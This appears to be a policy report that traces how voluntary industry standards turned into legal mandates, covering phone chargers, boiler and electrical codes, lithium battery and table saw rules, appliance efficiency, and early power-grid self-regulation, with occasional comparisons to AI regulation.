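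The history of Micro-USB partly supports Apple's objection. By 2014, companies and other interested parties were telling Vencovsky and colleagues that the agreement needed updating because phones were drawing more power. In the same evaluation, Vencovsky and colleagues assessed a possible law for 2017, assuming it would require Micro-USB. Such a law would have made the connector compulsory just as manufacturers were dropping it from better phones. Because the agreement was voluntary and had lapsed, manufacturers could move to USB-C without permission.

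To avoid this problem, the 2022 directive allows the Commission to change the required connector through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within two months. The Commission used this power in 2023 to update the technical specifications (guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), more than a year before the rule for phones applied.

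The procedure works well for new versions of USB-C, but less well for a rival connector. Before changing the rule, the Commission must consider how far the market has accepted the alternative, and a new connector can hardly gain acceptance while every phone must have a USB-C socket. A company could add a second socket, but space in a phone is scarce. It could also launch the new connector outside Europe first, or build a phone that charges only wirelessly, which the rule does not cover.

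So the objection has some merit for a company with its own new design, and the Commission accepted that the rule could reduce innovation in connectors if nothing offset it. The likely loss of innovation still looks small. Apple argued that its connector allowed thinner phones, but the Commission pointed to a USB-C phone from Xiaomi that was 6.8 mm thick, compared with 7.3 mm for an iPhone of the time. Apple also kept Lightning on its phones for eleven years, so waiting a year or two for approval would do little harm.

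### How much the law added

USB-C was already spreading when the Commission proposed the law. In 2021, about 39 percent of mobile phones, mostly cheap ones, still used Micro-USB, and about 20 percent of smartphones had a proprietary connector. The Commission expected Micro-USB to almost disappear by 2024 even without a law, based partly on an industry study, RPA's *Common charger 2.0* (2019). The Commission's impact assessment study of January 2020 had concluded that convergence on USB-C was "expected to occur anyway", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission impact assessment study suggests making USB-C connectors mandatory*.

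That left Apple as the only company that would have to change its phones' connector. Proprietary connectors were expected to keep 22 percent of the total in 2030 if the Commission did not act, according to its own forecast. Apple switched to USB-C with the iPhone 15 in September 2023, fifteen months before the deadline. It had already put USB-C on some tablets and might have changed its phones eventually, but its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, had said in October 2022 that the company would have to comply with the law. The law very probably brought the change forward, though it is hard to say by how many years. It also had a larger effect abroad than the 2009 agreement, because Apple sold the new phone with USB-C worldwide.

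The rule on separate sale also followed a trend. In October 2020 Apple and Samsung, which together had about half the market, announced that they would sell some new models without a charger. The Commission's consultants expected 48 percent of phones to come without one by 2023 even if the EU did nothing. Trinomics called the case for a rule "finely balanced" and said the decision was ultimately political.

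There is still little evidence of how the directive has affected phone users or waste. The European Commission's first report, *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026), came out on 30 June, six months late, and mainly considers which other devices the directive should cover. It favours adding virtual-reality headsets, personal drones, game controllers and wearables such as smartwatches, although including wearables would add about 116 tonnes of waste a year.

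In the sample behind that report, 11 of 17 drones and 8 of 20 headsets already had USB-C in 2023, although this was not required. Only 4 of 63 wearables did, partly because many are too small for the socket. A shared socket did not always make chargers interchangeable. More than 60 percent of device owners had at least once had trouble using a charger other than the one supplied, and the European Commission blames products that do not fully follow the USB specifications. The same research found that 84 percent of Europeans view the directive favourably, but this does not measure whether it has cut waste. A report on the effects of selling devices without chargers is due by 28 December 2026.

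### The dates

| | Micro-USB (2009 agreement) | USB-C (2022 directive) |
|---|---|---|
| **Need documented** | March 2009 at the latest | 2014, when the Radio Equipment Directive called for a renewed effort |
| **First written standard** | December 2010 | 2014 |
| **Most of the market complying** | 2011 | Between 2021 and 2024 |
| **Mandate in force** | None | 28 December 2024 for phones |

In both cases most new phones complied before any mandate applied, although manufacturers knew from September 2021 that a USB-C law was likely. The law took fifteen months from proposal to publication and another two years to apply to phones. The first agreement and the attempt to replace it took up most of the nearly sixteen years between the ultimatum and the mandate.

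## Steam boilers and electrical goods: private safety codes enforced by insurers, shops and local law

Phone makers had commercial reasons to settle on one plug even without a law. A factory owner in 1880 had weaker reasons to pay for a stronger boiler, because much of the damage from an explosion fell on workers and neighbours. Americans still ended up with strict private codes for boilers and, later, for electrical goods. Engineers and insurers wrote most of these codes, and insurers, shops and local inspectors made them hard to ignore. The same system has worked badly for cheap batteries sold online, and it never led manufacturers to fit most table saws with a brake that protects users' fingers.

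### Steam boilers

A boiler under pressure holds water far above its normal boiling point. If the shell cracks, much of that water turns to steam at once, and the blast can bring down a building. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes that thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe during the nineteenth century. Boiler explosions were killing hundreds of Americans a year around 1900.

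The danger had been on the public record for decades by then. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, reported to the federal government on the causes of boiler explosions. Congress regulated steamboat boilers in 1838 and more strictly in 1852, but it left boilers on land to their owners.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, was the first to police factory boilers on a large scale. Its policies included regular inspections, and an owner who refused to replace a corroded plate or a faulty safety valve could lose their insurance. Inspections cost Hartford far less than explosions did, and they gave it a record of which boilers failed and why. Insurers would need similar loss data before they could enforce AI standards in the same way.

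But owners did not have to buy insurance, and inspectors could only examine boilers that were already built. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* describes burning coals landing throughout the collapsed building and broken gas lines feeding the fires. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) reports that a Hartford manager found no sign of carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". If the manager was right, the factory needed a safer boiler design, because better inspections would not have prevented the explosion.

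Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, over manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference", and a five-man board published the rules in 1908. They were short. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* mentions a pressure limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers and guidelines for plugs and rivets. (ASME's own histories disagree about whether the state or the society set up the board.)

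Ohio had its own rules by 1911, and manufacturers now risked building a boiler that was legal in one state and illegal in the next. That year Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed a national code. ASME records that manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies took part, and that a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was a single book of 114 pages.

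So a state mandate came before the national private code and helped to produce it. A boiler code is a safety standard, but once several states had their own rules, it worked partly like a compatibility standard, because every manufacturer gained if all the states used the same code. Companies that had fought regulation in Massachusetts now had a reason to want uniform regulation everywhere.

ASME could not force anyone to follow its code, but states passed fairly short laws that required boilers to meet it, so legislators did not have to write the engineering rules themselves. Boiler makers formed a society to lobby for these laws. In 1919 state and city inspectors created the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which qualifies inspectors so that one state can trust another's approvals. Most states and Canadian provinces eventually put the code into law.

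Private organisations still do much of the enforcement. An inspector, often an insurer's employee, must check a new boiler during construction before the manufacturer may stamp it with the code mark. Many states also accept an insurer's inspections of boilers already in use. The state's main role is to penalise owners who don't meet these requirements.

Deaths fell substantially. The National Board counted 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels from 1992 to 2001, or about 13 a year in a much larger population. The code does not explain the whole decline, since electric motors replaced steam engines in most factories and welded seams replaced riveted ones. But boilers also ran at much higher pressures than before, so safer construction probably explains much of it.

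When states write a private code into law, they also give its committee power over who may sell, and members can abuse that power. In the early 1970s a company called Hydrolevel was selling a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant competitor sat on the ASME subcommittee responsible for such devices. He helped draft a question to the subcommittee, and its chairman, who worked for Hartford, wrote a reply that made Hydrolevel's product sound unsafe. The competitor's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law.

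### How the UL mark spread

Electricity gave fire insurers a similar problem. In 1893 they sent an engineer, William Merrill, to check the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year, with their backing, he opened a small testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL writes standards, tests samples and lets manufacturers put its mark on products that pass. Its inspectors also make unannounced visits to factories to check that the goods still match the tested sample.

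No federal law requires such a mark on most household goods. The main exception is the workplace, where federal safety rules require a recognised laboratory to approve most electrical equipment.

Local law plays its largest role in enforcing safety standards for equipment that is part of a building. Insurers, engineers and other groups agreed on a National Electrical Code in 1897, and states and cities have since made versions of it law. The code requires "approved" equipment, meaning equipment the local inspector accepts. Inspectors cannot test a circuit breaker on a building site, so in practice they look for a testing laboratory's mark. An electrician who installs unmarked breakers may have to remove them, so suppliers have little reason to stock them.

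Insurers add to the pressure when they charge more for a badly wired building or refuse to cover it. For plug-in products such as lamps, retailers matter more. A retailer may be sued if a lamp it sold starts a fire, and a certificate is a cheap way to show that it took care. Large chains therefore tend to ask suppliers for a certification mark. A manufacturer that skips the test loses sales through those chains, which usually costs it far more than the test. The standard is still voluntary, but manufacturers that depend on large chains have to meet it in practice.

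Some manufacturers can avoid private safety codes. No electrical inspector looks at an electric scooter charging in a hallway, and a buyer who orders one from an overseas seller bypasses the chain stores. The seller may also have no American assets for a court to seize, so the threat of a lawsuit is weak.

### Hoverboards and e-bikes

Hoverboards, two-wheeled boards that riders steer by leaning, became popular in 2015, before any safety standard covered them. They run on lithium-ion batteries. If one cell overheats, it can enter thermal runaway, a self-sustaining reaction that ignites the liquid inside the cell. The heat then sets off the surrounding cells. A good battery has a circuit that cuts the current when the voltage or temperature leaves the safe range, but many early hoverboards had poor circuits and poor cells.

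The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for consumer goods, received reports of 52 hoverboard fires between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016. In Compliance's *CPSC Issues Notice on Hoverboards* dates the first outline of UL's new standard, UL 2272, to February 2016. On 18 February, Howell (2016), the CPSC's acting head of compliance, wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers that staff considered any board that did not meet UL 2272 to be defective, and that the agency might seize such boards at the border or seek a recall.

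The letter had much of the effect of a mandate. The CPSC could already act against defective products, so it used a voluntary standard to define the defect and avoided years of rulemaking. In July 2016 ten companies recalled about 501,000 hoverboards. According to CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016), the online marketplace Alibaba also began, at the agency's request, to require safety certificates from hoverboard sellers. The CPSC was in effect asking a website to require certification, as chain stores do for lamps. UL published the full standard that November.

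Fires became less frequent but did not stop. Kaye (2018), the agency's next head of compliance, counted 283 incidents by February 2018, the vast majority involving boards that did not meet the standard. One was a house fire in Pennsylvania that killed two children. Reported incidents averaged about 20 a month before Howell's letter and 10 a month after. The comparison is rough, because the earlier period includes Christmas, when many people got new boards, and some of the later fires must have involved boards bought before the standard existed.

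By contrast, few electric bicycle manufacturers adopted UL 2849, a standard for e-bike electrical systems that UL published in January 2020, before most of the deadly fires. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products* (2026) reports a 2023 survey of physical shops in which 17 of 19 hoverboards, scooters and similar devices carried an accredited laboratory's mark, but only 10 of 93 e-bikes did.

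The threat of seizure plausibly explains the difference, since the CPSC did not send e-bike companies a similar letter until December 2022. But the sample is small and leaves out online sellers, whose products are probably worse. Across all these devices, the CPSC knows of 227 battery incidents from 2019 to 2023, with 39 deaths. More than half of the incidents happened during charging.

New York City has been hit especially hard, because its many delivery workers ride e-bikes and often charge them in apartments. The city's Local Law 39 of 2023 bars shops from selling, leasing or renting out devices and batteries without recognised safety certification. It took effect that September. These are the fire department's counts, as the department, the city council and local news outlets have reported them:

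| | Battery fires | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 268 | 18 |
| **2024** | 279 | 6 |
| **2025** | 292 | 1 |
| **2026, to early November** | 406 | 9 |

There were only 30 such fires in 2019, according to THE CITY, a local news site. The 2026 death count comes from the city council and seems to leave out six people who died in a Brooklyn fire on 5 November. EconoTimes' *New York City Battery Fires Reach 406 as Council Sets Safety Hearing* (2026) reports that investigators had not yet determined the cause of that fire.

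The fire department credited the fall in deaths to enforcement and a public awareness campaign (Khalifeh 2026, *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire days after similar blaze*). But the number of fires rose every year. If certified batteries were the main reason deaths fell, fires should have fallen too, unless the growing number of e-bikes offset the improvement. Advice on where to charge e-bikes could save lives without preventing fires. In the Bronx fire of October 2026, which killed four people, the burning e-bike blocked the way out of the apartment. Yearly death counts are also small enough that one or two bad fires could change the trend.

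The law restricts sales but does nothing about the uncertified batteries that people already own. Not all shops obey it, either. Khalifeh reports that in August and September 2026, three years after the law took effect, city inspectors visited more than 200 shops and issued more than 130 violations.

### When the regulator has to defer

The Consumer Product Safety Act limits the CPSC's power to replace a voluntary standard with a mandatory rule. The agency must rely on a voluntary standard if following it would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and products are likely to be in "substantial compliance". Where an industry has already adopted a standard, the CPSC can issue a rule only if it finds that the standard fails one of these two tests. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately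 reduce the risk.

This gives an industry a good reason to write and follow a strong standard, to avoid a mandate. It also gives the industry a reason to argue, whenever a rule looks close, that the latest revision of its standard needs more time to work. The law does not define how much risk reduction is adequate or how many products must comply for compliance to be substantial.

In June 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed a battery rule because it estimated that only about 45 percent of products met the voluntary standards, and because it found gaps in the standards themselves. None of them, for example, requires a test with a charger whose positive and negative contacts are reversed. The proposal would make three UL standards compulsory, add that test, and require battery cases that people can't open with an ordinary screwdriver. CPSC staff estimate that the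 rule would address at least 84 percent of the e-bike incidents they reviewed.

Based on recorded incidents alone, the rule's estimated benefits are $61 million a year, compared with costs of $147 million. But fire records have no category for lithium-ion batteries, so they probably omit many cases. If staff assume that e-bikes are as deadly as electric scooters, the estimated benefits rise to $473 million. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the two estimates. The CPSC argues that it does not need to show that a safety rule's benefits exceed its costs before issuing it.

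The CPSC sent an earlier version of the proposal for publication in 2025. That June, however, the Federal Register, where agencies must publish their rules, displayed only a note that its director had withdrawn the proposal. Members of the Senate Commerce Committee wrote to ask who had ordered the withdrawal. Meanwhile, the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would make the three UL standards mandatory without changes, according to Keller and Heckman's *CPSC withdraws lithium ion battery rulemaking*.

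Comments on the new proposal closed on 24 August 2026. PeopleForBikes, an industry group, reported in September that the Senate had confirmed two new commissioners, enough to restore the quorum that the CPSC needs for a final vote. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Fire fighters' union pushes battery safety rules after deadly NYC fires* (2026) reports that the firefighters' union called again for mandatory federal rules after the New York fires. A final rule would apply to products made 180 days or more after its publication. It could also displace differing state and local requirements, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Electric Scooters and e-Bikes*, so cities that acted early might have to change their rules.

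### Table saws

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. In 2017 the CPSC estimated that these blades caused about 54,800 medically treated injuries a year, including about 4,000 amputations, at a cost to society of roughly $4 billion.

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a safety brake for table saws in 1999. It runs a weak electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a finger touching the blade changes the signal, which triggers a spring that drives a block of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops within a few thousandths of a second and usually leaves only a nick. Gass offered the technology to the big toolmakers, but no licensing deal lasted. In April 2003 he and his partners asked the CPSC to require such protection, and their company, SawStop, soon began selling its own saws.

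The voluntary standard, also from UL, never required blade stopping. Revisions brought better guards, which many users remove, and a riving knife, a fin behind the blade that keeps the wood from pinching it and kicking back. Toolmakers sat on the committee, and a committee that works by consensus is unlikely to require a feature that most of its manufacturers do not sell. Compliance was never the main difficulty, because a saw could fully meet the standard and still cut off a finger.

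Toolmakers objected to the likely price increase and to SawStop's large collection of patents. The CPSC itself expected that a rule could more than double the price of the cheapest saws, to $300 or more. The patents could have forced competitors to pay SawStop or leave the market. That fear had some basis, since SawStop won an order in 2017 that blocked imports of a rival system from Bosch. In 2024 SawStop promised to give up one key patent if a rule took effect, but critics pointed out that it held many others.

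Lawsuits did not change the industry either. In 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to a worker who had badly cut his hand on a Ryobi saw, after his lawyers argued that the saw should have had this kind of protection. Occasional verdicts of that size presumably cost toolmakers less than redesigning all their saws.

The CPSC began work on a rule in October 2011, eight years after the petition. According to the Federal Register (2025), its 2017 proposal would have limited the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a probe standing in for a finger approached the blade at one metre per second, which gives the saw about 3.5 milliseconds to react. The CPSC estimated benefits of $970 million to $2.45 billion a year and costs of $168 million to $345 million, for a net benefit of at least $625 million a year.

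The agency published a revised proposal in November 2023, announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule, and formally withdrew it on 29 September 2025. Any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* says that regulations that "impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice, or reduce competition" are no longer priorities. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty" and predicted more amputations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*.

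The CPSC's duty to defer to voluntary standards probably slowed the table-saw rule, because each new kind of guard raised the question of whether the standard was now good enough. The duty did not end the rule, since the agency had concluded by 2017 that the standard was inadequate. The agency was also still pursuing other regulation. Retail Consumer Products Law's *CPSC takes another step to advance draft rule on lithium ion batteries* (2025) notes that the agency moved the battery rule forward one day after dropping the table-saw rule, even though the estimated benefits of the table-saw rule were much larger and more certain.

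One difference is that a battery fire can kill a neighbour who never chose the battery, while a table saw mostly injures the person using it, and a careful buyer can already pay more for a SawStop. That is a fair argument for letting hobbyists decide, but a weaker one for employees and students, who use whatever saw is in the workshop. Patents also mattered, because a battery rule, unlike a table saw rule, would not give one company control of the market.

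### The dates

| | Need documented | First written standard | Most of the market complying | Mandate in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boilers on land** | 1836 | 1908 in Massachusetts; 1915 for ASME's national code | After 1915; no good figures | 1908 in Massachusetts, later in most states |
| **Electrical wiring and fittings** | 1893 at the latest | 1897 for the national code | No good figures | At different times in different cities and states |
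| **Hoverboards** | Late 2015 | February 2016 | By 2023, at least in physical shops | No federal mandate; September 2023 in New York City |
| **E-bikes** | 2022 at the latest | January 2020 | Not by 2023 | No federal mandate; September 2023 in New York City |
| **Blade-stopping table saws** | 2003 | None | Never | None; the CPSC withdrew its proposal in 2025 |

Boilers on land went 72 years without a written construction standard, compared with only a few months for hoverboards. UL published its e-bike standard early, but three years later only about one in nine bikes in the CPSC's survey carried a mark.

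## Standby power and appliance efficiency: voluntary labels followed by legal limits

Wasted electricity costs insurers nothing and nobody sues over it, so the pressures that spread boiler codes and UL marks were mostly missing when governments began trying to make appliances more efficient in the 1970s. Governments usually started with voluntary targets, labels or industry agreements and ended with legal limits. The voluntary measures greatly reduced standby power, the electricity that devices draw while they are off or waiting for a signal, but refrigerators improved mainly around the time legal limits took effect.

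### Why buyers rarely pay for efficiency

A device that draws one watt (W) all year uses about 9 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which cost a European household roughly one euro in the late 1990s, according to Meier and Lebot's *One Watt Initiative*. A typical video recorder drew about 8 W on standby, so eliminating that draw would have saved its owner at most about €8 a year. The European Commission's *Policy Instruments to Reduce Stand-by Losses of Consumer Electronic Equipment* (1999) argues that even a "rational" buyer might ignore such a small amount and choose by quality, features, brand and price. Buyers also had no easy way to tell wasteful models from efficient ones, and The Economist's *Pulling the plug on standby power* still reported this problem in 2006.

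The person who pays for the electricity often doesn't choose the device. Pay-TV companies specified their customers' set-top boxes, and phone makers picked the chargers that came with their phones. Many buyers also overlook the running costs of large appliances such as refrigerators, which use far more energy. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Implementation of National Consensus Appliance Agreements Act* (2011) notes that a product's lifetime energy cost can be several times its purchase price.

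Unlike with boiler safety, much of the benefit of efficiency goes to the buyer. But a manufacturer can't charge for a saving that the buyer doesn't notice, and the other benefits, such as lower emissions and fewer power stations, go to everyone.

### Measuring standby power

Some standby use has a purpose, such as running a clock or waiting for a remote control. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *The History of Standby Power* attributes much of the rest to the external power supply, the plug-in block that converts mains electricity to a low voltage. These blocks made electronics cheaper to build and let a company sell the same product worldwide with different blocks. But the on-off switch was on the product, so the block kept drawing power when the product was off.

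*Should the next standby power target be 0-watt?* (Meier and Siderius) identifies a 1993 Swedish study of televisions and audio equipment as the first comprehensive study of standby power. Researchers elsewhere then measured whole homes. Harrington and Holt (2003) list average standby power of 87 W across 64 Australian homes, about 12 percent of household electricity, and 60 W across 100 Danish homes.

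In 1997 Alan Meier, a researcher at the Berkeley laboratory, proposed limiting every appliance to one watt of standby power. Under his plan, half of all appliances would meet the limit by 2005 and the rest by 2010, and each country would choose how to meet it. The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy policy, adopted the plan as a recommendation in 2001.

However, nobody had agreed on what counted as standby, and some devices had as many as ten modes. Meier and Lebot acknowledged that their plan was technically premature, because a target needs a test procedure and a test procedure needs a definition. The one-watt target was at first more of a slogan than a standard, but they thought the big manufacturers had understood it and were already working towards it.

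### What the voluntary phase achieved

Switzerland agreed on voluntary targets for standby power with manufacturers in 1996, starting at 5 W for televisions. In 1997, sixteen companies made a similar agreement with the European Commission, each promising to reduce the average standby power of the televisions and video recorders it sold to 3 W by 2009. Because the target was an average, a company could keep selling a wasteful model if it also sold enough efficient ones.

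Rezessy, Bertoldi and Persson, in *Are Voluntary Agreements an Effective Energy Policy Instrument?*, report that average standby power for televisions fell from 6.18 W in 1996 to 2.21 W in 2003, well below the target and six years before the deadline. The average for video recorders fell from 6.64 W to 3.53 W. The European Commission preferred such agreements because directives took a long time to pass, but it wanted them to cover at least 80 percent of sales and to include partly independent monitoring. It also kept legislation in reserve, so manufacturers knew, as with phone chargers, that a law might follow if they did too little.

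The 2009 target was also fairly easy to meet. Energy Star, a voluntary label that the US government started in 1992, allowed televisions 3 W on standby. Meier and Lebot found that televisions with the label already averaged 1.7 W in late 1998, when the European average was 4.4 W. The comparison favors the American sets, since only the better ones earned the label, but it suggests that companies could have met the target a decade earlier.

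Energy Star addressed the information problem directly by letting shoppers look for a logo instead of comparing wattages. But the label could also mislead them, because for televisions it covered only standby power. *Energy Star for TVs and VCRs* points out that a shopper might choose a labelled set that used more power when it was on.

New technology also helped. In the late 1990s mobile phone makers adopted a new kind of power supply, mainly because the old ones were larger than the phones. The new kind also wasted much less electricity, and it has since replaced the older type everywhere.

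Meier and Lebot expected voluntary targets to work well for a single, well-defined product but not for thousands of products from hundreds of manufacturers. Televisions and video recorders accounted for at most a quarter of standby power use, and they estimated that existing programmes covered perhaps 10 percent of the appliances that wasted power.

### How one large buyer can move a market

On 31 July 2001, President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to buy products that used no more than one watt on standby, where such products were available and cost-effective. The order applied only to federal agencies, but a large customer's requirements can change what a manufacturer sells to everyone.

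Suppose a company sells a million devices a year, 30,000 of them to the government, and earns $20 on each. A better power supply adds $0.25 to the cost of a device. Ignoring the order would lose the company the $600,000 it earns from government sales. Making a separate government version would cost $7,500 in parts plus, say, $400,000 for design, testing and storage. Putting the better part in every device would cost $250,000, which is the cheapest choice, so the 970,000 devices sold to other customers get it too.

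If the part cost $2, improving every device would cost $2 million, so the company would instead make a separate version for $460,000. A purchasing rule therefore works best for cheap improvements. Standby power fits, since one American proposal of the time assumed that a rebate of $0.25 per power supply would get manufacturers to switch.

The evidence on what the order achieved is suggestive at best. IEA 4E's *Benchmarking of the standby power performance of domestic appliances* (2012), using measurements of 26,000 products, found that from 2006 American televisions used about as little standby power as South Korea's, which were the best in the sample. The United States had no federal limit on television standby power, but most of the American figures came from a California register, and California had its own standby limits by then.

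### Europe's legal limits

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1275/2008* (2008) covered most household and office equipment at once. It limited power use in off mode to 1 W from January 2010 and 0.5 W from January 2013. The same limits applied to standby unless the device had a display.

Researchers measured about 6,300 products in European shops around the time the first limit took effect. *Low power mode energy demand of household appliances* reports that 18.5 percent exceeded the limit in off mode and 31 percent exceeded it on standby. So most products already met the one-watt goal, though manufacturers had known about the limit since 2008 and some had probably prepared for it.

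Televisions, which had a separate EU regulation with similar limits, have the longest record:

| | Average standby power of new televisions |
|---|---|
| **EU, 1996, before the industry agreement** | 6.18 W |
| **EU, 2003, six years into the agreement** | 2.21 W |
| **Belgium, 2011, after the first legal limit** | 0.41 W |
| **Belgium, 2014, after a tighter limit** | 0.34 W |

The Belgian figures come from *Review study on Standby Regulation* (Viegand, Huang and Maya-Drysdale, 2017). The samples differ, but about two-thirds of the total fall in watts had happened by 2003, under the voluntary agreement.

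IEA 4E nevertheless concludes that regulation, and signals that it was coming, moved the market further and faster than ordinary product development would have. Its main example is South Korea, which in 2005 announced targets for 2010. Korean microwave ovens fell to an average of 1 W, while those in other countries stayed near 2 W from 2007 to 2011. The comparison is useful because microwave ovens had received much less attention than televisions, but it rests on only 45 Korean ovens. Home audio equipment in Australia, which had no general standby limit, fell from 9 W in 2001 to nearly 1 W in 2011, though regulation abroad may have contributed, since many of the same companies also sold in Europe.

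The voluntary measures probably achieved most of the cut in televisions' standby power, and the law mattered more for less prominent products and for the worst models of every kind. Compliance took a few years. British inspectors found that only 50 percent of the radios they tested in 2010 met the rules, compared with 96 percent of the household appliances they tested in 2014.

Products then improved faster than the legal limits. Swedish inspectors' tests in 2014 and 2015 found average standby use of 0.22 W, less than half the limit. The EU adopted a revision in April 2023, and its first new limits took effect on 9 May 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). The revision adds products such as motorised desks and blinds, but it lowers the off-mode limit only to 0.3 W, and not until 2027. The revision, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/826* (2023), should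 save an estimated 4 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about as much electricity as a million European homes use.

Lower standby power per device has not necessarily reduced the total. Meier and Siderius point out that people now own many more devices that draw power all the time, and that a network connection alone can take several watts. One study of new American homes found that builder-installed equipment often used 650 kWh a year before anyone moved in.

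### Refrigerators and the law that manufacturers supported

The average new American refrigerator used more electricity almost every year from the end of the Second World War until 1972, when it reached 1,726 kWh a year. By 1994 the average had fallen 62 percent, to 653 kWh. *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards* (Nadel and Goldstein, 1996) traces the policies behind the fall.

Congress began in 1975 with voluntary targets to cut the energy use of new appliances by about 20 percent. California had created an energy commission the year before with the power to set binding limits. California and several other states began setting such limits before anyone could tell whether the voluntary targets were working.

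California's limits changed what manufacturers sold elsewhere. In the early 1980s, other states considered copying them but found that doing so would save little extra energy, because refrigerators and other appliances sold locally had already improved. As with government purchasing, a state's requirements can make it worthwhile for manufacturers to sell a single version everywhere, but this is not always the case. Carrier, an air-conditioner maker, argued in 1976 that market forces would bring efficiency, but came to support regulation after finding its efficient models hard to sell in places without limits.

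In 1978 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to set national limits. The Reagan administration opposed them, and in 1983 the department decided that market forces would save so much energy that limits would add no significant savings. Critics called this the "no-standard standard", and a federal court ruled it unlawful in 1985. Meanwhile California had adopted much stricter limits for refrigerators and air conditioners, and by 1986 five other states had set limits on at least one product.

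Manufacturers now faced a growing number of different state rules, each of which could require its own models, tests and stock. The home appliance industry offered to negotiate with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had petitioned for California's limits and sued the department. They agreed on national limits to be written directly into law, with a schedule for reviewing them. In return, states could set their own limits on the same products only if they showed "unusual and compelling" local needs. Reagan vetoed the resulting bill in 1986 but signed it on 17 March 1987, after Congress passed it again by overwhelming margins. Some current AI bills would also override state laws.

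The manufacturers had fought nearly every proposed limit for a decade, but they accepted a national one when the likely alternative was several state limits. Boiler makers had made a similar choice seventy years earlier.

Rising electricity prices and rebates from power companies also encouraged people to buy efficient refrigerators. But Nadel and Goldstein found that the biggest improvements came around the dates when new limits took effect, and that progress nearly stopped once the limits of the early 1990s were in place. Prices and rebates would probably have produced a smoother decline in energy use. Both worked for groups that campaigned for the limits, but the timing is still fairly strong evidence that the law made refrigerators more efficient.

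### Missed deadlines and rollbacks

The 1987 law required the Department of Energy to keep its limits up to date. By 1996 every review under way was behind schedule, some by as much as five years, and Congress had banned new limits for a year. Delays like these do more harm under a single national rule, because states can do little to set their own limits in the meantime. Klass (2010) argues for changing federal law so that states could innovate again without splitting the national market.

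The industry's position today is close to the 1987 bargain, but without the regular tightening. In *Changes to the Energy Policy & Conservation Act*, the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers (AHAM) asks Congress to stop "never-ending increases" in efficiency standards while continuing to prevent a patchwork of state ones.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy proposed a rule that would make new limits harder to issue. The department's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) presents the rule as a permanent end to mandates that raise costs and restrict choice. In practice it would revive procedures from the first Trump administration that the Biden administration had reversed, according to Tamborrino's *DOE proposes updates to process rule for energy efficiency standards* (2026). Walton's *DOE wants to ‘permanently end’ appliance efficiency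 requirements* (2026) quotes a consumer advocate who called the proposal an "obstacle course of restrictions".

Manufacturers welcomed a more predictable process but said it should not apply to limits the department had already finalised (Walton (2026), in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*). Companies that have already paid to redesign their products have little to gain from letting competitors avoid the same expense. Three federal judges added to the uncertainty in August 2026 when they told the department to reconsider its 2024 limits for ovens, stoves and cooktops (Farah (2026), in *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*).

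### The dates

| | Standby power | Refrigerators, United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Need documented** | 1993 | 1973 at the latest |
| **First written standard** | 1996, Swiss voluntary targets | 1975, federal voluntary targets |
| **Most of the market complying** | About 2010 for one watt in the EU | No good figures before the national limits |
| **Mandate in force** | January 2010 in the EU | Late 1970s in California; 1990 nationally |

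Europe took 17 years to go from the Swedish study to a legal limit on standby power. The United States took 15 years to go from voluntary targets for refrigerators to a national limit, which came more than a decade after California's first limits.

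## Power grids and nuclear plants: two industries that policed themselves

American electricity companies had more reason than refrigerator makers to police one another, because one utility's mistake can black out its neighbours and one reactor accident can turn the public against every reactor. Utilities agreed on rules for the power grid after a large blackout in 1965, and the rules stayed voluntary until another blackout in 2003 hit about 50 million people. Nuclear operators founded a much stricter body within months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it is probably the best-known success of industry self-regulation.

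### Voluntary rules for the grid

On 9 November 1965, a badly set protective relay in Ontario disconnected a power line and started a blackout that affected about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. Congress considered a federal reliability law, but in 1968 the utilities instead founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which set rules but could not punish anyone for breaking them.

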